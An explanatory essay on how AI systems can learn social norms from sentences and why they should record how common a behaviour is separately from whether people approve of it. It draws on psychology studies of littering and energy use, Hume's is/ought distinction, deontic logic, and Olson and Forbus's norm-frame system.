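# Teaching AI systems social norms through natural-language text, and telling what is normal from what is normative

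## Two meanings of the word norm

Social norms are a group's informal rules about which behaviour is fitting in a situation. Adults teach many of these rules to children and newcomers in words, and researchers in artificial intelligence have begun to build systems that learn norms from the same kind of sentence. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) gives the example of a care system for the elderly, which should not ask a woman about her husband if it has the information that he has just died. Programmers cannot write out every such rule in advance, because norms change with time and place, so the system has to be able to learn them.

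"People rarely eat on the bus" is about what people do, while "you should not eat on the bus" is about what they ought to do. A listener could easily treat the two sentences as a single lesson because both concern the same behaviour in the same place, but either can be true without the other. On a five-minute bus ride, people rarely eat, although nobody would mind if they did. On an overnight coach, most passengers may agree that one should not eat, because of the smell, while half of them eat anyway.

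### What people do and what they approve of

The psychology paper *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) defines a descriptive norm as what most people do in a situation, and an injunctive norm as what most people approve or disapprove of there. A descriptive norm influences people by giving them information. If everyone is doing something, it is probably sensible, and copying them saves the trouble of working out why. An injunctive norm influences people through the prospect of approval or penalty. People often approve of what is typically done, so the two norms coincide much of the time and are easy to confuse. They differ in two cells of the table below.

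| | People approve | People disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Keeping quiet in a library | Cheating |
| **Rare** | Giving up a weekend to help a stranger move house | Shouting in a library |

Cheating is the example that Olson and Forbus use: it happens a great deal, and few people would call it permissible. (A good deal of behaviour has no place in the table because nobody minds either way, such as which seat a passenger takes.)

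Cialdini and colleagues used littering to set the two norms against each other, since most people disapprove of litter even where there is plenty of it. In one experiment, 139 hospital visitors returned to their cars in a parking garage and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper, with no bin in sight. The researchers had either cleaned the floor or scattered rubbish on it. In the littered garage, 41 per cent of visitors dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11 per cent in the clean one. When an accomplice first drew the visitors' attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of them, the figures were 54 and 6 per cent.

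A later experiment, with 127 visitors, kept the garage full of litter but varied whether it lay scattered or was swept into piles. Sweeping barely changes the evidence of what people do, but it adds a sign that somebody objects. After watching the accomplice drop a handbill, 45 per cent of visitors littered among the scattered rubbish and only 18 per cent among the piles. When the accomplice merely walked past, sweeping made hardly any difference (33 against 29 per cent). The main comparison rests on 59 people, and the researchers acknowledged that visitors may have particularly disliked someone who littered beside neat piles. Still, the result is hard to explain if people respond only to how common littering is. FORRT's *Social Norms* describes a 2021 replication, which again found that a clean or dirty setting changes how much people litter.

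### From "is" to "ought"

Philosophers noticed the gap between reporting behaviour and prescribing it long before psychologists did. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume remarked that writers on morals reason for some time about what is, then switch without notice to what ought to be. He objected that "this ought, or ought not, expresses some new relation or affirmation", so a writer must explain how it can follow from premises that contain no "ought". Scholars still dispute whether he thought such an explanation impossible or only asked for one. The modest reading is enough for someone teaching a machine, because even an accurate count of how often passengers eat does not by itself show whether they should.

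In a footnote in the same part of the *Treatise*, Hume applies the thought to ingratitude. If people are generally grateful, an ungrateful man is an exception to a general rule, but Hume asks why that alone should make him criminal. A few pages later he adds that rarity cannot separate virtue from vice either, since heroic virtue is as unusual as the most brutal barbarity.

It is tempting to lay the two distinctions on top of each other, with the descriptive norm as the "is" and the injunctive norm as the "ought", and Olson and Forbus do so. The fit is loose, because the word "normative" covers two different things. Cialdini and colleagues define injunctive norms in one place as what most others approve or disapprove of and in another as what ought to be done. Three sentences show the difference:

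- People rarely eat on the bus.
- People here disapprove of eating on the bus.
- Eating on the bus is wrong.

A survey could settle the claim about disapproval, just as a head count could settle the claim about habit, because both are claims about facts of a group. Only the claim that eating is wrong falls on the "ought" side of Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought." A system that had learned every injunctive norm of a town would have an accurate record of what the townspeople approve of, but no ground for concluding that they are right. Nor does a group's keeping up a norm show that the norm is good for the group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular.

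A relativist, who thinks that right and wrong consist in what a community accepts, will reply that to learn what a community approves of simply is to learn what is right there. On that view the inference does go through. But it goes through by way of a philosophical thesis that no collection of sentences about buses and libraries contains, and it yields a different answer for each community. Hume himself traced vice to a feeling of disapproval in the person who contemplates the act, which may look like support for the relativist. He did not mean just any disapproval, though. The feeling counts as moral only when one considers a character in general, without reference to one's own interest, and a poll of what passengers dislike makes no such allowance. (Psychologists probe whether people draw a line of this sort with the moral-conventional task, which asks whether an act would still be wrong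 if the authorities allowed it.)

### Obligatory, optional, impermissible

"Approve" and "disapprove" are too coarse for many norms. A group may require a behaviour, forbid it or leave it to the individual. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, has a standard vocabulary for this. In the traditional scheme, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), every act has exactly one of three statuses, and obligation is the only basic notion. Write O(p) for "it is obligatory that p". Then:

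- p is **obligatory** if O(p);
- p is **impermissible** if O(not p);
- p is **optional** if neither O(p) nor O(not p).

Two weaker statuses each cover a pair of these. An act is permissible if it is obligatory or optional, that is, if O(not p) is false. It is omissible if it is optional or impermissible, that is, if O(p) is false. Someone who calls eating on the bus omissible says only that a passenger need not eat, and leaves open whether a passenger may. The weaker statuses are useful to a learner who has good reason to rule out one of the three but can't yet choose between the other two.

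Logicians developed the scheme by analogy with necessity and possibility. Whatever is necessary is true, and whatever is true is possible. The analogy fails because people don't always do what is obligatory, and they sometimes do what is impermissible. We therefore can't infer by logic alone whether an act occurs from its status, or its status from whether it occurs, so each of the two bus sentences needs its own evidence.

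However, under the traditional definitions, the threefold division holds only if obligations never conflict. If a dinner guest's hosts think she must accept a second helping and her own family thinks she must refuse it, accepting is both obligatory and impermissible, which the division does not allow. Tying each status to a particular group and context removes much of the problem, because accepting is then obligatory among the hosts and impermissible at home.

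### Context, sanctions and expectations

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, includes this dependence in her definition of a social norm, which always holds for some population and some type of situation. A norm of revenge usually applies to members of a kinship group, and lapses if the death was an accident. The duty to return a favour may not apply if the gift was a bribe. Even what counts as fair varies, since the rules for allotting donor organs differ from those for allotting places on a doctoral programme. A listener therefore learns little from "Be quiet" until they work out where and to whom it applies.

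Groups maintain many norms through sanctions, which penalise breaches. Laws are enforced through courts and fines, while the sanctions for social norms are informal and range from gossip to open censure and ostracism. Bicchieri also counts rewards for compliance as sanctions, and she notes that some social norms are not enforced at all. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives enforcement a larger role. It defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, required or forbidden, which typically appear as regularities in behaviour that social sanctions and pressure keep in place.

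Sanctions give a learner evidence that it cannot get from how often people do something. When a prohibition works, hardly anyone does the forbidden thing, and an observer cannot tell from this alone whether people are following a rule or abstaining for some other reason. For example, a hundred bus rides on which nobody eats a sandwich are compatible with both a strict rule and no rule at all. An observer would learn more from seeing someone frown at a passenger who unwraps one.

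Norms can also shape behavior that looks nothing like compliance. Bicchieri cites the ethnographer Colin Turnbull, who reported in 1972 that the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers, mended leaking roofs at night to avoid offers of help that they would later have to reciprocate. He also wrote that they hunted alone and in secret so that nobody could claim a share of the catch. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have found few and missed the norm of reciprocity that explained the secrecy.

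In Bicchieri's account, people's beliefs about one another sustain social norms. She separates *empirical expectations*, beliefs about what others do in a given kind of situation, from *normative expectations*, beliefs about what others think one should do there. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies, and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think one should. Some people prefer to follow it only if they also believe that those others may punish or reward them. Because the preference is conditional, a worker who believed that her colleagues wanted pay to go by seniority would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education. By contrast, people brush their teeth in the morning whether or not they expect their neighbours to do the same.

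Expectations can be false, and this matters to anyone who learns norms from informants. In the early 1970s, interviewers in Oregon asked landlords whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Bicchieri describes how a similar error can sustain a norm that people dislike. Women who would prefer not to wear a veil may each take the others' compliance as a sign of religious conviction, conclude that everyone expects it of them, and comply as well. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. If asked about the norm, any of these women would sincerely report that the others approve of it, even though few of them privately do.

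### Instruction and testimony

Olson and Forbus match the two types of norm with two kinds of teaching. Instruction, such as "you should not eat on the bus" or simply "do not eat on the bus", expresses what the speaker wants the hearer to do. Testimony about habits, such as "people often run in the park", reports what the speaker has experienced, and it is true or false and can be checked by observation. Following the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, they treat an instruction as the expression of an act of will, which is not true or false in that way.

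Still, a listener can use the fact that somebody gave the instruction as evidence. A driver who tells passengers not to eat gives them reason to think that he disapproves of it and, to the extent that he speaks for others, that the group does too. The inference about the group is weaker, because he may have a private dislike of crumbs or may misjudge other people, as the Oregon landlords did. He may also be giving only prudential advice, like the advice to drive on the same side of the road as everyone else to avoid a crash. An instruction gives little guidance about how common a behavior is, and it can even mislead. A company may put up a sign against eating because its passengers keep eating.

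A statement about what people usually do is direct evidence of how common the behavior is, though it is limited to what the speaker happened to see. It is also indirect evidence of approval, because groups tend to approve of what their members usually do. But a learner who relied on that tendency would be wrong about cheating, which can be common even where people disapprove of it. Neither statements about what people do nor statements about what they approve of are direct evidence that the behavior is right.

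Outside language, one episode can supply both kinds of evidence. Olson and Forbus describe a child who watches her sister share a toy and then hears their mother praise the sister for it. The sharing is a small sample of what people do, and the praise is a sign of what they approve of. If the mother had only remarked later that children often share their toys, the child would have had evidence that sharing is common but not that people approve of it.

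## Why a learner should record frequency and approval separately

The child in the last example saw her sister share a toy and then heard the praise for it. The simplest way for a machine to store the same evidence is to keep one acceptability score for each behaviour, which both the sharing and the praise raise. This does little harm for sharing, because people do it fairly often and also approve of it. It fails for behaviour that people often do but condemn, and for behaviour that they seldom do but don't mind.

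People will also ask the system about frequency and approval separately. A nurse planning her round in a care home needs to know how often residents skip their tablets. If a resident asks whether he may skip his tablets, the answer should not depend on how many of his neighbours skip theirs. A robot that carries meals down the corridor needs to know both how common running is there and whether it is approved of, since it should expect visiting children to run but should not run itself.

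### Cheating under one score and under two

Suppose a system learns about an examination hall from four sentences: "students often cheat", "you should not cheat", "students rarely leave early" and "you may leave early". Olson and Forbus grade frequency in five steps (never, rarely, sometimes, often, continuously) and approval by three deontic statuses (impermissible, optional, obligatory). A designer who wanted a single score could space the five frequencies evenly from 0 to 1, count the three statuses as 0, 0.5 and 1, and average the two grades. Cheating and leaving early would then both score 0.375, even though only cheating is forbidden.

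| Behaviour | Frequency | Approval | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Often (0.75) | Impermissible (0) | 0.375 |
| Leaving early | Rarely (0.25) | Optional (0.5) | 0.375 |

The two behaviours come out the same. An invigilator cannot tell from the score which of them to watch for, and a student cannot tell which of them the rules allow. With the two grades kept apart, each can read the answer off the table. Different weights would separate this pair, but would bring some other pair together, or nearly so. (A designer could choose weights so unequal that the system could recover both grades from the total, but that would be two scores written as one number.)

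The single score also makes a behaviour look more acceptable when the system learns only that it is common. If someone later tells the system that students cheat continuously, its score for cheating rises to 0.5, the same score as something students sometimes do and are allowed to do, such as chewing gum.

Olson and Forbus's system avoids confusing frequency with approval by recording them separately. After reading "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal", it classed stealing as impermissible in answer to one question and said that it happens sometimes in answer to another. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) raise a related worry about reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to obtain more reward. They argue that the reward function will not separate the personal preferences of the people around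 the system from the norms of their community unless designers add further distinctions.

### How each kind of norm changes behaviour

The garage experiments described earlier are evidence that frequency and approval don't always push people in the same direction, and the other littering studies by Cialdini and colleagues varied the two influences more cleanly. If both always pushed the same way, a system that had to predict people could perhaps manage with one score.

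In a women's dormitory where researchers had removed the bins, 484 residents found a flier in their mailboxes. When the floor was clean, 10.7 per cent dropped the flier, compared with 26.7 per cent when rubbish covered the floor. Only 3.6 per cent dropped it when the floor was clean except for a hollowed-out piece of watermelon rind. The researchers think one conspicuous piece of litter draws attention to how clean the rest of the floor is. An earlier test with 358 visitors to an amusement park pointed the same way (18 per cent littered when the path was clean and 10 per cent when it had one handbill on it), but that difference could have been chance. The effect may not be dependable, because FORRT's *Social Norms* says the 2021 replication found that even a single piece of litter can lead people to drop more.

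At a public library, the researchers left the litter on the ground as it was and varied only the message on handbills they put on 259 visitors' cars. Ten per cent of visitors dropped the handbill when it asked them not to litter, compared with 25 per cent when it invited them to an art museum. The rates for handbills about recycling, turning off lights and voting were 15, 18 and 22 per cent. Students had earlier rated those three norms in the same order, from closest to furthest from the norm against littering. The overall trend was statistically significant, but the only significant difference between individual handbills was between the anti-littering and art museum ones. Behaviour shifted with the reminder of what people disapprove of, while the evidence about how many people litter stayed roughly constant.

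Cialdini and colleagues could not measure what these people were thinking. They concede that the lone piece of rind may have worked by reminding residents that others object to litter, rather than by showing that few people litter. They think one could perhaps explain the results without descriptive norms, but not plausibly without injunctive ones.

Public notices often mix frequency and approval. Signs in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park used to warn visitors that thieves were taking 14 tons of petrified wood a year. The signs were meant to convey disapproval, but they also told visitors that many people take the wood. In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) tested which message visitors responded to. They placed marked pieces of wood along three paths and rotated four signs among them over five weeks, during which 2,655 visitors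 passed. Visitors took 7.92 per cent of the marked pieces near a sign stating that many past visitors had removed wood from the park, and 1.67 per cent near one that read "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park". The other two signs put the same messages positively, by stating that the vast majority of visitors had left the wood in place or by asking visitors to leave it. Losses there were almost equal, at 5.00 and 5.33 per cent.

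These percentages represent few thefts, about 19 of 240 pieces for the worst sign and 5 of 300 for the best. The researchers counted pieces, so one visitor could have taken several. Every path had a sign, so the study cannot show that the message about past thieves led to more theft than having no sign would have. The signs also differed in their pictures as well as their words, and the most effective one showed a thief's hand under a red circle and bar. Even so, a system that combined "many people take it" and "please don't take it" into one score would have missed the largest difference in the study.

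The park's warning also shows how a learner can record frequency incorrectly. Fewer than 5 per cent of visitors take any wood, according to the researchers, but the park has about a million visitors a year, so even this small share takes tons of wood. A listener who heard "many visitors steal wood" and stored "often" would have wrongly inferred that a large share of visitors steal.

In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) tested the effect of adding a sign of approval to a report of what others do. They read the electricity meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, and left a message on each door giving the household's recent use and the neighbourhood average. On half of the messages, chosen at random, they also drew a happy face for households below the average and a sad face for those above it. The table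 gives the change in daily use over the following week, in kilowatt-hours.

| | Average only | Average plus face |
|---|---|---|
| Households above the average | −1.22 | −1.72 |
| Households below the average | +0.89 | +0.24 |

Households that had been using little electricity used more after learning the average. Among those that also received a happy face, the rise was 0.24, too small to distinguish from no change. The pattern was similar three weeks after a second message, with a rise of 0.98 for low-use households that saw only the average and 0.10 for those that also saw the face.

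Some of this movement may have nothing to do with the messages. A household that happens to use very little in one fortnight will tend to use more in the next, and the researchers could not measure this drift because they told every household the average, which left no untreated group. The drift should have affected thrifty households equally with and without the face, so the gap between those two groups is better evidence. However, Schultz and colleagues mainly compared each group with its own earlier use, and finding a clear rise in one group and an unclear one in the other is weaker support than testing the gap directly. Even so, an energy assistant given only the average would have no basis for treating a thrifty household differently from a wasteful one, since both are away from the average.

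The households with the face could easily reconcile the report with the judgement. In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) tested what people do when the two conflict. They used the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has no say. They shifted the dictators' expectations of what other dictators do, and of what other dictators think one should do, towards selfishness or fairness. When the two expectations conflicted, the expectation about behaviour predicted how a dictator would choose. Bicchieri and Xiao report that the expectation about approval had no significant effect once they controlled for the expectation about behaviour.

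This does not prove that approval had no influence, and the park signs show that approval is not always the weaker influence. But visitors to the park read about either approval or behaviour on a given sign, whereas the dictators had to weigh one against the other. The dictator experiment is therefore a reason for a system that predicts people to give frequency more weight when the two diverge. The system can notice that they diverge only if it has stored both. The result gives the system no reason to recommend selfishness when somebody asks for advice, because it shows only what people tend to do under conflicting expectations, which is a fact about frequency.

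### People often blend the two

People do not always keep frequency and approval apart. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) asked 92 online participants about 20 quantities, such as hours of television watched per day. A third of the participants estimated the average amount, a third gave the ideal amount and a third gave the "normal" amount. For television, the answers were 4.0 hours for the average, 2.3 for the ideal and 3.0 for the normal amount. The normal amount lay between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, about twice as many as expected by chance. A statistical model using both the average and the ideal also predicted the normal amount better than one using the average alone. Bear and Knobe chose quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ, so the 20 are not a typical sample of everyday judgements.

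When asked about cheating in an exam, participants put the average share of students who cheat at about 35 per cent, the ideal share at 3.5 per cent and the normal share at 16 per cent. If a system stored only the normal share, an invigilator relying on it would expect fewer than half as many students to cheat as participants believed did. The figure would be equally poor as advice to students, because it is more than four times the share participants considered ideal.

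No fixed formula combines the average and the ideal into the normal amount. For money cheated on taxes, participants put the normal amount slightly above the average (637 against 605), although their ideal was far lower, at 136. When the researchers repeated the study with a larger sample, three of the six exceptions recurred. They conclude that something besides the average and the ideal must play a part, perhaps other statistics such as the most common value. A designer who stored only "normal" amounts therefore could not calculate the average from them, even knowing the ideal.

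In a further experiment, Bear and Knobe controlled what people learned by showing 302 participants a hundred pictures of an invented hunting tool, a "stagnar", for one second each. Every picture carried a grade from A to F for how well a stagnar of that length worked, and the researchers varied the average length and the best length independently. Participants then set a slider to show either a normal stagnar or an average one. The "normal" settings shifted towards both the average and the best length. The "average" settings followed the average and moved slightly away from the best length. So when asked for the average, participants could report it without blending in the ideal.

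That result leaves open how the mind stores the information. People may keep two values and combine them whenever they judge what is normal. Bear and Knobe grant that their data do not rule this out, but they find it unlikely, partly because people use words like "normal" and "weird" so often and learn what is normal directly from hearing them. The question matters less for designing a machine than for psychology. A machine that stores frequency and approval separately can blend them when it needs to understand a speaker who says "normal", but it could not recover them if it had stored only the blend.

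People's habit of blending frequency with approval also affects what they teach. Knobe (2022) argues in *The Average Isn't Normal* that people ordinarily use a value-laden notion of the normal rather than the statistical average. If he is right, a teacher who tells a machine that "it's normal to leave a tip" may be reporting a habit, endorsing it or doing both, so the machine should not record the sentence as only a report of frequency.

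Children infer what people should do from what people do. Bear and Knobe describe an experiment by Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2016), who told children that members of a group always eat orange berries. Although nobody had told them of a rule, the children inferred that it would be wrong for a member to eat another kind. In other studies, children protested when someone departed from an action they had only watched an adult perform confidently, and some also copied and defended steps that served no purpose.

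Bear and Knobe conjecture that the children may get from "they always do it" to "they should do it" through the notion of normality, because a child who takes the berries to be normal for the group has already partly judged them to be right. In Gulf News' *Caught in the normalisation trap*, an opinion piece about their research, they applied the same idea to adults. They argued that as Donald Trump kept doing things as president that people would once have thought outlandish, his actions would come to seem more normal and therefore less bad. Their experiments did not follow anyone's opinions over time, so they did not test this prediction. The same mechanism raised the approval score for cheating in the examination hall as cheating became more frequent.

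### Whether a norm needs both

There is a reasonable case for tying frequency and approval together. Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid an action in a given context, provided that enough community members demand this of one another and enough actually do it. Sarathy (2020), whom Olson and Forbus quote, gives nearly the same definition. Malle and colleagues illustrate the demand condition with coffee. Many people put milk in theirs, but they do not demand it of each other, so taking milk is a widespread preference rather than a norm. Queueing at the counter is a norm because customers both do it and insist on it.

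The condition that people comply also matters, because without it a robot that learned its manners from an old etiquette book would acquire rules that everybody has dropped. Bicchieri and Sontuoso note in *Game theoretic accounts of norms* that, on Bicchieri's account, people's willingness to conform depends on both kinds of expectation, which also favours a joint condition. A demand that nobody meets may then have little influence on what people do, which fits the behaviour of the dictators.

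Olson and Forbus reply that the joint definition rests on an "optimal world assumption", and that a system should allow approval and frequency to diverge, as they do with cheating. But cheating is a weaker counterexample than they suppose. If 35 per cent of students cheat, 65 per cent do not, and a defender of the joint definition could call that enough. The overnight coach is a stronger counterexample, because half of the passengers eat although most passengers think that one should not. If compliance falls a little further, the joint definition implies that the norm has lapsed, even though the smell annoys the passengers as much as before. A system that then deleted the norm would stop warning newcomers about something that still offends people. The first condition already excludes the forgotten rules in the etiquette book, since people no longer demand what those rules prescribe, so the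 compliance condition is not needed to exclude them.

The disagreement is smaller in practice than the definitions suggest. Malle and colleagues write a norm formally as

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩,

where S is the community, C the context and A the action. D says whether people prescribe or prohibit the action, f measures how strongly they demand this, and P is the extent to which they obey. They mention a proposal to put D on a scale from −1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest prescription. Demand and compliance thus have separate places in their record as well, and what remains in dispute is mainly when to call the record a norm. Olson and Forbus will store a behaviour with any combination of the two values, and apply the word "norm" afterwards to some of the combinations. That order is safer, because a system can change its threshold later without having thrown evidence away.

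Recording frequency and approval separately helps only if designers measure each one correctly. In one experiment, Malle and colleagues showed 100 people pictures of scenes and asked whether particular actions were prescribed or prohibited there. They treat the share of people who said yes as an index of prevalence. But that share measures how far people agree about a rule, while P in their formula stands for how far people obey it. Students could all agree that cheating is prohibited in an exam hall even if a third of them cheat.

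A learner that records frequency and approval separately can still treat habit as evidence of approval. Suppose experience elsewhere suggests that people accept 90 of every 100 common behaviours and condemn the other 10. A robot that sees people picnicking on a lawn every day, and has no other evidence, can reasonably guess that picnics are acceptable. Then a park keeper tells it that one should not picnic there. Suppose a keeper objects to 8 of the 10 condemned behaviours and, out of private dislike, to 4 of the 90 accepted ones. People condemn 8 of the 12 behaviours the keeper objects to, so the robot should now think there is about a two in three chance that people disapprove of the picnics.

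A robot that had recorded each picnic as a vote for approval would reach a different conclusion, because one objection would carry little weight against 200 picnics. Each further picnic is more evidence that picnics are common, but once that is well established, another picnic adds almost no evidence about whether people approve. Olson and Forbus's system records where each piece of evidence came from, so a designer could treat instructions differently from observed conduct and let a single instruction settle a norm, however much conduct the system had observed.

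A lack of sanctions can be informative too. Olson and Forbus imagine a child on her first visit to a Texas Roadhouse restaurant, who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor. She looks to see whether anyone objects, and nobody does. This gives her reason to think that throwing shells is allowed there, but she still can't tell whether it is obligatory or optional.

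## Turning a sentence into a stored norm

To keep frequency and approval apart, a system needs a record with a place for each, and some way of filling in that record from ordinary sentences. Olson and Forbus call their record a norm frame. It has four slots: a behaviour, the context in which people do it, its evaluation and its prevalence. The evaluation can be any of the three deontic statuses or one of the weaker two, permissible and omissible, and the prevalence is one of the five frequencies. Their frame for eating on the bus has these values:

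| Slot | Value |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Eating |
| Context | On a bus |
| Evaluation | Omissible |
| Prevalence | Rarely |

The system represents the behaviour as `EatingEvent` and the context as `Bus-RoadVehicle`. Both are concepts in NextKB, a large database of everyday actions, objects and places, so the system can infer that eating is something people do and a bus is somewhere they can be.

A frame must have a behaviour and at least one of the two grades, but the rest can stay blank because teachers seldom supply everything at once. "People often run in the park" gives a frequency but no evaluation, while "you should not steal" gives an evaluation but no place. If a park keeper later says that one should not run there, the system can add the evaluation to the existing frame. Olson and Forbus took this approach from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued in 1967 that logicians should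 treat an event as a thing in its own right, to which they can attach any number of details.

### When a frame counts as a norm

Olson and Forbus call a frame a descriptive norm if its prevalence is "often" or "continuously", and an injunctive norm if its evaluation is "obligatory" or "impermissible". Their bus frame is neither, because its prevalence is "rarely" and its evaluation is "omissible". This is consistent with their view that a frame may be only a potential norm, but it makes the bus an odd example.

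"People never eat on the bus" is a bigger problem. Olson and Forbus offer it as the expression of a descriptive norm, but its frame has the prevalence "never", which their definition excludes. The definition also excludes "rarely", which appears in one of their training sentences, "People rarely talk in elevators". The fault seems to lie in the definition. Cialdini and colleagues define a descriptive norm as what most people do, and if people never eat on the bus, most people refrain from eating there. The definition of an injunctive norm already treats both ends of its scale alike, because calling eating impermissible amounts to calling not eating obligatory. Adding "never" and "rarely" to the descriptive definition would treat both ends of the frequency scale alike too, without changing the stored frames.

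Another difficulty is that "often" can refer to a share of occasions or a share of people. One of the researchers' test questions is "How often is someone singing at a recital?", and the expected answer is "often". Somebody sings at a great many recitals, but most people in the room sit and listen. The frame therefore meets the definition of a descriptive norm even though most people there don't sing. It doesn't show whether the frequency counts occasions or people, and it has no slot for who performs the behaviour, so a robot that learned from it how to behave at a recital might start singing from the audience.

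### Reading "Do not eat on the bus"

Olson and Forbus trace one sentence, "Do not eat on the bus", through the whole system. A parser first works out the grammar and replaces the English words with concepts from NextKB. Slightly simplified, the result is:

```
not (discourse1)

discourse1:
  performedBy action1 (missing subject)
  isa action1 EatingEvent
  eventOccursAt action1 context1
  isa context1 Bus-RoadVehicle
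```

The inner block describes an event of eating on a bus, and the negation applies to the whole block. Modal words add more layers. In "You should not eat on the bus", the negation encloses an "ought", which encloses the event.

The system then uses hand-written rules to try to prove that the speaker is introducing a norm. This reasoning is abductive, meaning that it starts from the conclusion that would make sense of the sentence and looks for the parts that support it. If the sentence introduces an injunctive norm, it should contain an evaluation and a behaviour, and perhaps a place. Here the negation supplies the evaluation "impermissible". For a sentence about habits, a different rule matches a frequency word such as "often" or "rarely".

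Negation can't be the whole signal, since "John did not wear clothes at work" contains one too and forbids nothing. The missing subject, which marks the sentence as a command, is the likely difference. (A later version of the system met this very sentence in a test and correctly ignored it.)

Next, the rules identify the behaviour and the context, which also resolves some ambiguous words. When the parser can't resolve a word's meaning, it keeps all the remaining possibilities. In "You can run in the park", for instance, "run" could describe a person or water. The behaviour must be an action or a state of a person, so the rules discard the water meaning. The context must be a kind of location. In the bus sentence, eating and the bus both meet these requirements. If the speaker names no place, the system records the most general location it has.

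Finally, the system builds a frame from these parts and checks whether it already has one with the same behaviour and context. If a driver has already told it that "you may eat on the bus", it attaches the new sentence to the existing frame as further evidence. Otherwise it stores a new frame.

### What "may" and "should" are taken to mean

The rules translate English modals into deontic statuses as follows.

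| Words in the sentence | Status stored |
|---|---|
| "ought to", "should", "must" | Obligatory |
| A command with no modal, such as "Sit in church" | Obligatory |
| "can", "may" | Optional |
| "should not", "must not", "cannot", "do not" | Impermissible |

The entry for "may" departs from strict logic, in which "you may eat" means only that eating is not forbidden, since anything obligatory is also permissible. Olson and Forbus store the narrower "optional" because of the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that hearers expect speakers to be as informative as the conversation requires. A driver who thought that passengers had to eat would say "must", so when he says only "may", they can infer that eating is up to them. A passenger who asks "Can I eat here?" only wants to know whether eating is forbidden, so Olson and Forbus read "can" in such questions as "permissible".

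Reading "can" or "may" as "optional" is a sensible default, because people rarely announce permission for something compulsory. But a speaker can cancel the suggestion that an act is optional, as in "You may eat on the bus, and on a trip this long you really should." A system that stored "optional" after the first half would register a conflict with the second half, although the speaker has not contradicted himself. The researchers' data contain a similar pair, "You can eat in the kitchen" and "You should eat in the kitchen", for which they set the expected answer to "permissible" by hand. The two sentences would have agreed if the system had read "can" as "permissible" from the start. The system keeps the original sentence with the evidence, so a designer could change the reading later.

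Unlike the formula of Malle and colleagues, the norm frame has no separate term for how strongly people demand something, so it loses the difference in strength between "should" and "must". A later set of test sentences includes "You should eat at a dinner-party" and "You must wear clothes to a dinner-party". The table lists both as obligatory, although most hosts would sooner forgive a guest for not eating than for not wearing clothes.

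The table also lacks "need not" and "don't have to", the most natural ways to teach that a behaviour is omissible, so no single sentence it covers would produce the evaluation in the researchers' own bus frame.

### Where the wording misleads

Some sentences contain words that suggest a norm but express none, or express a different one. The examples below show what a program would produce if it applied the table literally.

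| Sentence | What the speaker means | What the table yields |
|---|---|---|
| "You must change trains to reach the airport" | A necessary step towards a goal | Obligatory |
| "You can walk there in ten minutes" | An ability | Optional |
| "Have a biscuit" | An offer | Obligatory |
| "Boys don't cry" | A habit, a rule or both | No entry |

Olson and Forbus are aware of the first two problems. They borrow Kelsen's example that poison may be a means of killing, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to give poison. English uses "must" for both a necessary means and an obligation, and "can" for both ability and permission. Olson and Forbus describe no rule for telling these senses apart. The type constraints don't help, because changing trains and walking both count as human actions. A program could catch some cases by looking for a stated goal, such as "to reach the airport", but speakers often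 leave the goal unstated.

The rules handle bare commands as long as the command states a duty, but offers, recipes and good wishes have the same grammatical form. Even a genuine command can come out slightly wrong. Given the training sentence "Walk in the hallway", the system reports that walking in the hallway is obligatory, but a teacher who says this normally means that children should not run. Taken literally, the stored norm would also prohibit standing still.

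### "Boys don't cry"

"Boys don't cry" has no modal verb and no frequency word. Sentences like this, which describe a category without a quantifier such as "most" or "all", are called generics. A program would have trouble even finding them, because no language has a form used only for generics (Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, 2025, *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*). "Birds lay eggs" is about birds as a kind and "Birds are singing outside my window" is about a few of them, though both start with the same bare plural. Listeners use tense, context, gesture and intonation to tell the two apart.

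A generic can also state a rule while appearing to report a habit. Leslie (2015) observes in *Hillary Clinton Is the Only Man in the Obama Administration* that someone can insist that boys don't cry while knowing that they do. "Friends don't let friends drive drunk" became a slogan because friends do let each other drive drunk. A system that took the slogan to mean that this never happens would get the frequency badly wrong and miss the rule.

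Philosophers disagree about where the rule comes from. Leslie locates it in the noun. She builds on experiments by Knobe and two colleagues on cases like that of a physics professor who clings to a theory against all the evidence. People are willing to say that such a person is a scientist in one sense but not in another. On Leslie's account, "boy" also has a second sense, roughly "someone who lives up to the ideals of boyhood", and boys in that sense don't cry. Ariel Cohen, whose 2001 analysis she rejects, locates the rule in the structure of the sentence, which can have either of two logical forms:

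- Gen x [boy(x)] [does not cry(x)]
- in-effect(!(boy(x) → does not cry(x)))

The first generalises about boys. In the second, "!" turns the conditional into a rule, and the sentence as a whole states that the rule is in effect. Leslie objects that this analysis gives two sentences of the same shape radically different structures, when an ambiguous noun would explain the difference more simply.

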